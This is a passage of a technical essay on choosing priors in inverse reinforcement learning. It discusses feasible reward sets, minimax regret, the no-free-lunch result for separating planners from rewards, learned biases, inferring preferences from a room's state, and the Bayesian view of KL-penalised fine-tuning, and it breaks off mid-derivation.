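The correction has odd implications for Ben, though. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C_1 = 1$, the cap on values is 10 for the two plans in which he stays in the village, and about 3.2 for the two in which he moves. A value of 10 equals a reward of 1 every year forever. So if Ben should stay, the reward from his preferred city job can be anything from −1 to 1 a year, but if he should move, it can only be between −0.32 and 0.32. It is implausible that people who belong in cities have milder feelings about their work, but the prior assumes this because it makes the volumes equal.

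Equal weight has a weaker meaning for noisy choosers. The rewards behind each policy form a thin slice of the space of rewards, and the construction gives every slice the same volume, as long as each action has a minimum probability and the cap on advantages is high enough to allow that minimum. Ana's slices for making tea half the time and a third of the time, which had lengths of 2 and 1.31 in the square, now have equal lengths. But this doesn't make every share of tea equally probable, because slices near the extremes lie further apart. If the minimum probability is 1% and the cap is just high enough to allow it, the prior gives a 52% probability that she makes tea on fewer than 10% or more than 90% of mornings. A flat prior over shares from 1% to 99% would give 18%.

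### Average rewards that replay actions

The purpose of the construction is to plan for a new environment using the average of the feasible rewards, which minimises the average loss. Under the corrected prior, this average has a simple formula. The values are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero in every state and the terms in $V$ disappear. The advantage is zero for the action the person took and averages $-C_2/2$ for the others. After shifting and rescaling, the average rewards are:

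| Model of behaviour | Average reward of an action |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect optimiser, state visited | 1 if the person takes the action there, 0 if not |
| Perfect optimiser, state never visited | $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of actions |
| Noisy chooser, causal-entropy model | $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| Noisy chooser, Ramachandran and Amir's model | $\ln\pi(a\mid s) - \ln\max_b \pi(b\mid s)$ |

The formulas for noisy choosers assume that the person visits every state. The third row is the trivial reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers considered it and showed that it can lead to errors in new environments. They add a reason for using it: it minimises the average error under their prior when no other assumptions are available.

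The method needs only a record of behaviour, and a small one is enough. If a perfect optimiser visits 20 states, and each appears in at least a tenth of the recordings, 60 sufficiently long recordings are enough to recover the average reward exactly with 95% probability. If the model of behaviour is right, a policy that is optimal for the average reward in the original environment is also optimal there for the person's true reward.

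New environments are harder, as Lazzati and Metelli illustrate on a 10-by-10 grid where a simulated person can move in four directions or stay put. The person moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, the four movement actions are reversed, so the action that used to move the person right moves them left. The policy from the average reward closely resembled a policy designed to mimic the person's actions as far as possible. It tends to repeat the same actions even though they now lead the opposite way. The main difference is that the mimicking policy gives more weight to states the person visited early or often, while the average reward treats all visited states alike. The results for noisy choosers were similar.

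Mimicking might be what the person wants if they like the action itself. But if they were walking towards something, they now end up further away. The simulation compares the policy with a mimic, not with a known true reward, so it shows what the method does without testing whether the person would want it.

These averages treat people almost as if they valued their actions and not the outcomes, but outcomes can matter indirectly, because a person's familiar actions are available only in familiar places. Take a driver who always turns left at the church to get home, and suppose there are two actions in every state and $\gamma = 0.9$. After the council rebuilds the junction, turning left earns 1 for repeating the action, then $1/2$ per step in unfamiliar territory out of town. Turning right earns 0, then 1 per step for repeating the driver's usual actions at home. If the evening lasts one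 step after the turn, the totals are 1.45 for left and 0.9 for right, so a car that maximizes the total drives out of town. If the designer divides the same evening into three steps, the totals are about 2.22 and 2.44, and the car goes home, although the driver's preferences haven't changed.

This result comes from assuming a symmetric cap on values, which makes every state worth zero on average. Since the states then don't differ in average value, only the actions are left to explain what people do.

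Lazzati and Metelli would reply that they don't claim people's rewards follow this distribution. They call the prior a "mathematical tool" for reaching a compromise between optimism and caution. This answers the complaint that the prior describes people badly, and answers it well. It also explains why the prior can change with the environment, which would be strange for a belief about Ben's tastes. However, the policy it recommends is exactly the one that somebody who held this belief would choose, so the driver is no better off if the car drives out of town.

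The equal weighting can also fail in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with an example that amounts to this one. Ben can do either of two jobs without leaving the village, and the corrected prior makes each equally likely to be his favourite. Conditions then change so that taking the second job means moving to the city for good. A very patient Ben stays if the first job is better than city life. Suppose his favourite job and city life are each worth between −1 and 1 a year, and his other job is worth up to 1 less than his favourite. The same prior then gives him only a 40% chance of staying, and the chance falls towards 25% as that limit of 1 is raised. The chance is below 50% because, in the half of cases where the first job isn't his favourite, the prior lowers its value before it is compared with city life.

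### Planning for the worst reward function

If every prior makes assumptions, why not do without one? The learner knows which reward functions fit the behaviour, and can look for a policy that does acceptably well for all of them. The usual measure is regret, which is how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for a given reward function:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}$$

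A policy's maximum regret is its highest regret under any feasible reward function, and the minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) attributes the minimax-regret criterion to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The paper prefers this criterion to averaging over a prior, partly because it limits the worst-case loss.

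For example, suppose Ana makes tea twice as often as coffee, and an assistant has to choose between making her tea and taking her for a walk, which has a known reward of 0. If her rewards for drinks lie between −1 and 1, the reward for tea is between −0.31 and 1. The regret of making tea is then at most 0.31, and the regret of the walk is at most 1, so the assistant should make tea. It can lower its maximum regret further by choosing at random. If it makes tea with probability $q$, its regret is at most $0.31q$ when the reward for tea is negative and at most $1-q$ when it is positive. These bounds are equal at $q = 77\%$, where the maximum regret is 0.23.

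| Assumed range of rewards | Maximum regret of tea | Maximum regret of the walk | Best probability of making tea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 77% |
| −10 to 10 | 9.31 | 10 | 52% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −2 to 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 43% |
| No limits | Infinite | Infinite | Undefined |

The percentages for the first three ranges are the same as the earlier probabilities that tea beats the walk under a flat prior on the same range. The two methods agree because the best $q$ is the fraction of tea's possible rewards that lie above zero. They match this closely only because there are two options and one unknown, but the match shows that the range can completely take over the prior's role. Changing the lower limit from −1 to −2 is enough to make the walk the better single choice.

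The last row shows why the designer must specify the range. Without limits, every option can be infinitely bad, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. Lazzati and Metelli say it isn't clear what bias researchers introduce when they use a cube of rewards to fix this, and that the minimax policy is generally hard to compute.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the worst-case approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* because they have a feasible set of rewards but no distribution over it. They limit rewards to between 0 and 1. In their demonstration, a simulated agent called Alice travels along a three-lane road and values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left (the true value is 0.39) from six pieces of feedback, made up of demonstrations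 and comparisons.

The feasible rewards allow any answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The learner reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary feasible reward could give an error of 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so six pieces of feedback don't establish which way Alice prefers to steer. A method that returns a single reward function would not show this. But the estimate depends on the limits placed on the rewards. An empty stretch of road is worth 0, so the lower limit rules out Alice disliking any of the objects. The upper limit matters too, because comparisons remain true if we double all the rewards. If the feedback consisted only of comparisons, raising the upper limit from 1 to 2 would double both the estimate and the possible error, though Alice's answers would be the same.

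A feasible set can also be cruder than a prior, because each reward function is either in or out. Suppose the care robot's rewards for health and illness can each be anywhere between −1 and 1, and it has no evidence about the patient. Giving medicine and withholding it then have the same maximum regret, so the best the robot can do is toss a coin. With a prior, the designer could make a preference for illness very improbable. With only a set, the designer has to either take that preference as seriously as a preference for health or rule it out completely, which would leave the robot unable to help the rare patient who refuses treatment for good reasons.

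*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses minimax regret using a policy-dependent distribution over reward functions, which makes its relationship to priors explicit. The distribution can put extra weight on the reward function under which the policy being judged has the most regret. Minimax regret therefore still weights reward functions, but the weights vary with the policy.

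A compromise is to use a set of priors and see whether they agree. The driverless taxi's three designers disagreed about whether to take the slow road. A taxi that used all three priors could detect this disagreement and ask the passenger. This is more honest than picking one prior, but someone still has to decide which priors to include. If the set contains every possible prior, it includes one that assigns probability 1 to Ana preferring coffee, and that prior won't change however often she chooses tea. If the set contains only a few similar priors, their agreement is weak evidence.

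### Even over rewards, choices or outcomes

None of these repairs is neutral in every respect. If Ben is very patient, the village has a 1/3 probability of being his favourite under a prior that treats his three yearly rewards alike, but a 1/2 probability under one that treats his four plans alike. Treating outcomes alike gives 1/3 if the outcomes are three lives, or 1/2 if they are two places. Because the first two probabilities differ, no prior can satisfy all three requirements, however we count outcomes.

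This proof covers only Ben's village, and the requirements don't always conflict. If Ana chooses perfectly between tea and coffee, for example, all three requirements give each drink a probability of 1/2. For a patient person choosing between places, the requirements conflict when some places offer more possible lives than others, which is usually the case.

It can also be impossible for one prior to be even over plans in two different environments. Suppose Ben instead stands at a crossroads, where one road leads permanently to the village, one to the bakery and one to the bookshop. He now has three plans, so an even prior has to make the village his favourite with probability 1/3. In the original environment that probability had to be 1/2, so no prior over Ben's rewards is even over plans in both. Lazzati and Metelli's example with the two jobs shows only that their prior is uneven in the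 second environment. An ordinary flat prior over the three rewards happens to be even in both of their environments.

None of these results shows how often the conflict arises in realistic problems, or how much harm it does. The disagreement can be large in principle. If the city has ten jobs, treating rewards alike gives the village a probability of 1/11, while treating plans alike still gives it 1/2.

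## Simplicity as a default when a person's rationality is unknown

Whatever method is used to choose a prior over rewards, the learner needs a model of behaviour to learn anything from what a person does. If the person's rationality is unknown, the learner has to infer that too, and needs a prior over the ways a person can be irrational. Simplicity looks like a promising basis for both priors, because scientists prefer simple hypotheses in nearly every field and the preference doesn't seem to favour any particular view of people.

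### Weighting by description length

The most general way to measure simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K_L(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in a programming language $L$ that outputs it. A simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit:

$$P(x) \propto 2^{-K_L(x)}$$

A simplicity prior would help with the driver who turns left at the church. Suppose the commute has 20 junctions with two possible turns at each, the city has 1,024 destinations, and the driver chooses perfectly. A preference for being home takes 10 bits to describe, enough to name one destination in 1,024. A separate preference for each turn takes 20 bits, one per junction. The prior therefore favours home by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1, and predicts that the driver will turn right once the council has rebuilt the junction. Simple hypotheses often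 generalise well because a short description has little room for the details of one road layout.

These figures depend on the language. If a language had a one-bit command for "the usual turns", the prior would favour the turns instead. A program that translates one language into another limits how far the complexities measured in them can differ, but that limit can be arbitrarily large. Someone therefore has to choose the language, which plays the same role here as the base measure does in a flat prior.

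### Splitting a person into planner and reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that simplicity can't identify what people want if we don't know how rational they are. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

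Suppose the learner's job is made as easy as possible, so that it already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up. Even then, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

This is a no-free-lunch result, meaning that no method can succeed without assumptions, and it is much worse than partial identifiability with a known model of behaviour. A year of tea at least ruled out half of Ana's possible reward functions, but without a known planner it rules out none. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood becomes

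$$P(\pi\mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners.

How much could an assistant lose by acting on the wrong reward function? Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues from 2017. Let $D$ be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least $D/2$. To see why, suppose the policy $\pi'$ has regret $D$ under $R$. For any other policy $\pi$,

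$$\text{Regret}(\pi,R) + \text{Regret}(\pi,-R) \geq D$$

because the best policy for $-R$ does at least as well under $-R$ as $\pi'$ does. At least one of the two regrets must then be $D/2$ or more. Like minimax regret, this concerns the worst reward function and doesn't tell us how much an assistant would typically lose.

### Clara's cake

Clara eats a slice of cake every evening, says afterwards that she wishes she hadn't, and then brushes her teeth. A sensible explanation is that the cake is worth 0.4 to her tonight and −0.6 tomorrow, when she feels ill, but she gives tomorrow only half the weight it deserves. The slice therefore seems to her to be worth $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, and she eats it. Its actual value is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so an assistant should talk her out of eating the cake but not out of brushing her teeth.

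Armstrong and Mindermann define three degenerate pairs that fit any policy. For Clara they are:

| Planner | Reward function | Advice to the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores rewards and always returns Clara's policy | 0 for everything | Nothing is worth doing for her |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for what Clara does, 0 for anything else | Never talk her out of the cake |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what Clara does, 0 for anything else | Talk her out of the cake, and out of brushing her teeth |

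All three pairs make the same predictions as the sensible explanation in every situation. The reward function in the second row also matches Lazzati and Metelli's average reward for a perfect optimiser in the states the person visits. Clara's regret doesn't help to choose between the pairs, because saying "I wish I hadn't" is another of her actions, and the second row gives it a reward of 1.

Another compatible pair reverses both the reward function and the planner of the sensible explanation. The cake is worth −0.4 tonight and, because Clara likes feeling ill, 0.6 tomorrow. Her planner gives tomorrow half weight and picks whatever looks worst. The slice therefore looks worth −0.1, which is worse than nothing, so she eats it. An assistant that optimised this reward function would bring her more cake, since the slice is worth 0.2 when tomorrow gets full weight.

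### How short the bad explanations are

Anyone would reject these explanations, and a simplicity prior might be expected to do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't be relied on to do so. Any compatible pair generates the policy, because we can apply the planner to the reward. A few fixed instructions then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If those instructions take at most $c$ bits, and $p_\pi$ is the planner that always returns $\pi$, then for every compatible pair

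$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \leq K_L(p,R) + c$$

The same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. In particular, it holds when $(p,R)$ is the simplest compatible pair, so all three are within $c$ bits of the minimum. Reversing the signs of both halves also takes only a short instruction, so

$$|K_L(-p,-R) - K_L(p,R)| \leq c$$

where $-p$ is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative.

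The bounds assume a reasonable language, in which $c$ is small. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the bounds fail in some languages, such as one that represents the sensible pair by the single symbol 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long description.

The driver example shows how the first bound works. Describing a preference for 20 separate turns seemed to take 20 bits, but we can also describe it as a preference for "whatever turns led home on the old map". That takes the 10 bits for home plus the length of the phrase. However long the commute is, the explanation based on home can be shorter than the one based on turns by at most the length of that phrase.

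A small difference in length can still mean a large difference in probability. If the sensible pair were 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, the prior would favour it by about a million to one. The first bound therefore doesn't show that a simplicity prior would favour a degenerate pair.

The result about reversed signs is harder to avoid. In an ordinary programming language, "pick the lowest" is about as long as "pick the highest", and −0.6 is about as long as 0.6, so the simplicity prior would give Clara's reward function and its exact opposite similar probabilities. If an assistant optimises the opposite one, Clara gets the worst possible result under her real reward function.

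### Is the sensible explanation longer?

To conclude that the prior would favour degenerate pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be well above the minimum length. They conjecture that it is, for several reasons. A sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so a pair has to specify whose judgement it follows. And people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

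These reasons show that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture is about how it compares with the shortest description of the person's behaviour, which is complicated too. If Clara really wants to be healthy but gives tomorrow too little weight, saying so may be the shortest way to describe what she does. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to add something to that description.

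A better argument for the conjecture is that the sensible pair determines both what Clara does and how large a mistake each action is. In the first two degenerate pairs she never makes a mistake, and in the third she loses 1 at every step. If no short program can calculate the size of her mistakes from her behaviour, the sensible pair takes extra bits to specify, and 20 extra bits would make it about a million times less probable. Nobody has found such a program for people in general, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but nobody has shown that there isn't one.

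This argument is consistent with the success of simplicity in physics, even though physics also has degenerate explanations, such as a list of everything that happens in place of the laws of nature. Physicists mainly want predictions, and if two theories predict different results for an experiment, they can run it. Clara's pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation and differ only in what they imply would be good for her, so no experiment on her behaviour can separate them.

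Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, but the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planner that picks the action with the highest reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use different degenerate pairs in different situations.

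### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. These concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can deduce them from observation. For example, "people don't like feeling ill" is an assumption about rewards, and "people give tomorrow too little weight" is one about planners. Either would rule out the explanation that Clara eats cake in order to feel ill. The paper's own examples include the judgement that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean the person wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise.

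Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others are being irrational, and often agree with each other. The no-free-lunch result applies to people as well, so they must share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity. This is encouraging for anyone designing an assistant, because it means usable assumptions exist. Writing them down may still be very hard, just as people can easily recognise a face but struggle to explain how they do it.

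Armstrong argues in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that updating a prior over rewards on what people do requires a bridging assumption, which specifies what each piece of behaviour reveals about preferences. Starting with a broad prior therefore doesn't avoid these problems. A man who keeps returning to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot and recommends the dish to his friends presumably likes it, but his visits reveal very little if he owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks the dish.

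In Armstrong's next, more worrying example, a person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. A learner that assumes people know and communicate their own rewards has to find a reward function that fits both facts. One such function gives heroin a high value whenever the person has been forced to take it, and the best policy for that function may be to force them. A rule against ever changing someone's preferences would go too far, since it would also stop an assistant from persuading a person to try strawberries they would come to love. Armstrong wrote the post in reply to Rohin Shah, who agreed that updating over all reward functions on the assumption that people are rational would probably be unsafe. Shah claimed only that a system that acts optimally under a fixed prior won't manipulate its own learning relative to that prior.

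### More data, or a look inside

Watching Clara in more situations may not reveal what she wants, because a learner that assumes perfect rationality can always add another distinction to make behaviour look rational. Shah discusses the example of seatbelts in an interview with Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP. If Clara wears a seatbelt, she evidently cares about staying alive, but the learner could conclude that people mind dying in accidents and don't mind dying of whatever cake causes.

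Simplicity helps here because every added distinction makes the reward function longer. A single tendency to undervalue the future could explain the cake, the late nights and the unpaid bills. But the reverse explanation, in which Clara wants to be ill, tired and in debt, and plans badly, is about as short. So we first need to assume that people usually do what is good for them by their own standards, and simplicity can then help us choose among the remaining explanations.

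Information about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is playing as if he has it. If Alice wants money, she stays in because the cards make her likely to win. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she stays in because his confidence suggests that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but Alice estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

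If Alice were a computer program with well-labelled variables, we could read off which calculation she used. A brain has no labels, so a scientist would have to work out which pattern of activity represents the chance of winning. We would also need to assume that people really want the goals they reason toward. That seems reasonable for poker, but less clear for someone with an addiction.

### Learning biases from data

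Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer a person's biases from behaviour. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares of positive or negative reward. One kind planned perfectly. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation in one of two ways. Each of these six kinds also had a noisy version, making twelve.

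A neural network played the part of the planner. It took a map and a reward function and returned a policy, so the researchers could adjust both the network and the rewards until they fitted the behaviour. They assumed that each kind of person plans in the same way on every map. To get around the no-free-lunch result, they then tried two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards on the remaining 1,000.
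- The learner knows no rewards, but assumes that people are close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

To score each inferred reward function, they planned perfectly with it and measured how much true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | All twelve kinds | Perfect planner | Noisy optimiser |
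| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assumes noisy optimisation | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Network, starts near-optimal, then learns | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network, learns with neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, no learning of biases | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

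Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. But the network that used neither extra assumption got almost no reward, even though it predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the next best method. A learner can therefore predict people's behaviour well and still fail to learn what they want, as the no-free-lunch result implies.

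Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain from learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a network. The exact planner, which made no allowance for bias, did beat both learning methods for all five kinds of people who were biased but not noisy, but it did far worse with most of the noisy ones. In these grids, being wrong about noise usually hurt performance much more than being wrong about bias.

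The test was also fairly lenient, since Shah told Filan that success depended mostly on finding the single best square. He also said that using one network for all the maps acts somewhat like a simplicity prior over planners, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Simplicity therefore helped in this experiment once another assumption had ruled out the opposite reward function.

Both extra assumptions are harder to justify for real people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption of a shared planner. Known rewards are also rare. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets double the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. But that holds only for someone who treats probabilities correctly, which is again an assumption about the planner.

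Knowing a person's bias can make their rewards easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards was larger. An optimistic person would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which would reveal their preference.

Recent work also tends to assume either the person's reward or how they make decisions, then infer the other. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the reward as given and infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with a different mix of tendencies to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the mix from 125 trips per driver. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to recover than one with minor consequences, such as ignoring cones,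 because the danger of hitting a car made the simulated drivers pay attention anyway. The biases with the most serious consequences may therefore be the hardest to learn from ordinary driving.

People's planning can also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's mistakes assume a policy that never changes. If Clara gradually learns to skip the cake, such a method would treat her first and latest evenings as equally good guides to her preferences.

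## Defaults learned from people

If no rule yields a neutral prior and a learner needs assumptions about people, a designer could base those assumptions on evidence about people. For example, the care robot's designer needed to know how much more often patients prefer health to illness than the reverse. The designer could estimate this from earlier patients' preferences, but couldn't derive it from symmetry.

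### What earlier patients reveal

Suppose again that every patient prefers either health or illness, with a strength of 1 either way. The share $\theta$ of patients who prefer illness is unknown, so the robot starts with a distribution over $\theta$ and updates it each time it learns a patient's preference. If the starting distribution is uniform and $n$ earlier patients have all preferred health, the probability that the next one prefers illness is $1/(n+2)$. After 98 patients, this is 1%, so the robot no longer concludes from one skipped dose that a patient prefers illness.

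A hierarchical prior draws each person's reward function from a population distribution and places a hyperprior over the possible population distributions. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applies this idea to IRL. The demonstrations can come from several people doing the same task or from one person doing several tasks, and each person or task has its own reward function.

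Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the hierarchical model on randomly generated problems with simulated demonstrators. A model with a single reward function for all the demonstrations could find better policies than the demonstrators' own. The hierarchical model did clearly better than that, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. But they drew the true rewards from a hierarchical model too, so the test doesn't show how well such a model describes people.

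How much should other people's tastes affect the estimate for Ana? Suppose the learner knows that the gap between tea and coffee averages 1 across many households, in favour of tea. Ana's first few mornings point to a gap of −1, in favour of coffee, with a standard error of 1. If gaps follow a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate weights each figure by its precision:

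$$\hat g = \frac{1/\tau^2 - 1}{1/\tau^2 + 1}$$

| Assumed spread between households ($\tau$) | Estimated gap for Ana | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +0.6 | prefers tea |
| 1 | 0 | indifferent |
| 2 | −0.6 | prefers coffee |

With records from many households, the learner can estimate the spread. With only a few, the answer depends heavily on the hyperprior.

The hyperprior also continues to affect the probability of preferences that nobody has shown yet. If the robot starts with the Jeffreys prior for $\theta$, then after 98 patients the probability that the next one prefers illness is about 0.5%, half the earlier figure for a uniform prior. After 9,998 patients, the Jeffreys prior still gives half the probability that the uniform prior does. The density that Jaynes derived for an unknown success rate gives a probability of zero, so the robot could never recognise a patient who wanted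 to stay ill.

Even with the uniform hyperprior, the robot gets slower to recognise an unusual patient as it learns about more ordinary ones. After 98 ordinary patients, the next patient has to skip five doses before the robot rates a preference for illness as more likely than not. After 9,998, the next patient has to skip ten. This is reasonable, because such patients have turned out to be rarer, but it is worse for the few who do prefer illness.

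Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model also depends on a choice of description. They make each person's rewards positive and have them sum to 1 across the states, so no state can be worse than nothing. They find the noisy-choice formula "awkward and hard to justify", so they also offer a second model that replaces it with a prior on how far a person's policy falls short of the best one. This model still uses a base measure to spread probability over the reward functions that fit, in this case what they call an arbitrary measure, such as one that counts each reward function once.

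### What people have left intact

A robot can also get evidence about people's preferences without watching them. A symmetric prior gives it no reason to protect anything in a room, but people have usually been using the room before the robot arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the room's condition is therefore evidence of what they want.

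In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she cares about it. Suppose Alice has two equally short routes through the room, one of which would break the vase. If she doesn't care, she takes each route half the time. If breaking the vase would lower her reward by 3 units, the noisy model predicts that she will avoid breaking it on 95% of trips. The probability that the vase survives ten separate trips is about 1 in 1,000 if she doesn't care and 62% if she does. The unbroken vase favours the explanation that she cares by about 630 to 1.

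The general method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, extends this reasoning to every history that could have produced the room. Let $s_0$ be the state the robot finds, and $w$ the weights in Alice's reward function. The causal version of maximum-entropy IRL gives the probability of each possible history, so

$$p(s_0\mid w) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history}\mid w)$$

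The algorithm looks for the weights that maximize the probability of $s_0$ multiplied by a bell-shaped prior on the weights. At each step, it computes how each history would change the weights if Alice had demonstrated it, then averages these changes in proportion to each history's probability. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward its designer specified, using a constant to set the balance between them.

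Shah and colleagues compared their method with a robot that followed only the specified reward and with two more cautious methods. One penalised any change to the room's features, and the other penalised making states harder to reach. In these tests, they gave their own method Alice's starting point.

| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalise change | Penalise lost states | Infer from the room |
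| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Succeeds | If penalty is small | If penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
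| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The apple and battery cases are the most interesting because general caution can't reproduce the robot's behavior in them. The robot infers from two apples in a basket that Alice wants apples picked. Using up a battery is irreversible, so a cautious robot avoids it, but a running train and a missing battery suggest that Alice approves of it. The robot also infers that she dislikes having batteries, which does no harm here but could elsewhere. Shah and colleagues designed these small grid worlds to display the method's properties, so the results show what it can do but don't measure how often it would work in a real house.

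In the last row, the room contains no evidence of whether Alice cares about the distant vase. She never had a reason to walk near it, so it would be intact either way. The inferred weight stays near zero, the centre of the prior, and the robot walks through the vase. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting point with a uniform distribution over all possible ones, the robot avoided the vase. Some of the histories it then considered began at the purple door, from where Alice's shortest route would have broken the vase. Knowing less about where Alice started improved the result only because these incorrect histories made the intact vase count as evidence that she cared about it.

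The method also requires an assumption about how long Alice has been at work. If the assumed time is too short, almost any preference could explain the room. If it is too long, the method still infers what not to break, but it underestimates how much Alice wants apples, because picking only two in 100 steps would imply that she didn't want them much.

More generally, the method assumes Alice chose whatever she could have changed. It also assumes known dynamics and hand-coded features. If the learner thinks a tenant could have replaced the wallpaper when the lease forbids it, the method will mistake the landlord's taste for the tenant's. The method can also miss real preferences. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the method wouldn't infer this because human effort didn't put it there.

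A robot also can't learn the value of actions that only it needs from people's behavior. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) imagine a fruit-picking robot that learns from people who judge ripeness partly by touch. The robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn it around and look at the other side, but the people never did this. The designer therefore has to supply a prior for the penalty on such inspections.

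### The pretrained model as a base measure

Language models can draw on much more human evidence. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, most of it written by people. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model on those judgements to score answers, and adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. To keep the language model from changing too much, they usually penalise its departure from a reference model, $\pi_0$, the language model before this adjustment.

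Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what this objective amounts to. Let $r(x)$ be the reward for answer $x$, and let $\beta$ set the size of the penalty. The adjusted model $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Define $\pi^*(x) = \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $r(x) = \beta\ln[\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)] + \beta\ln Z$ turns the objective into

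$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$$

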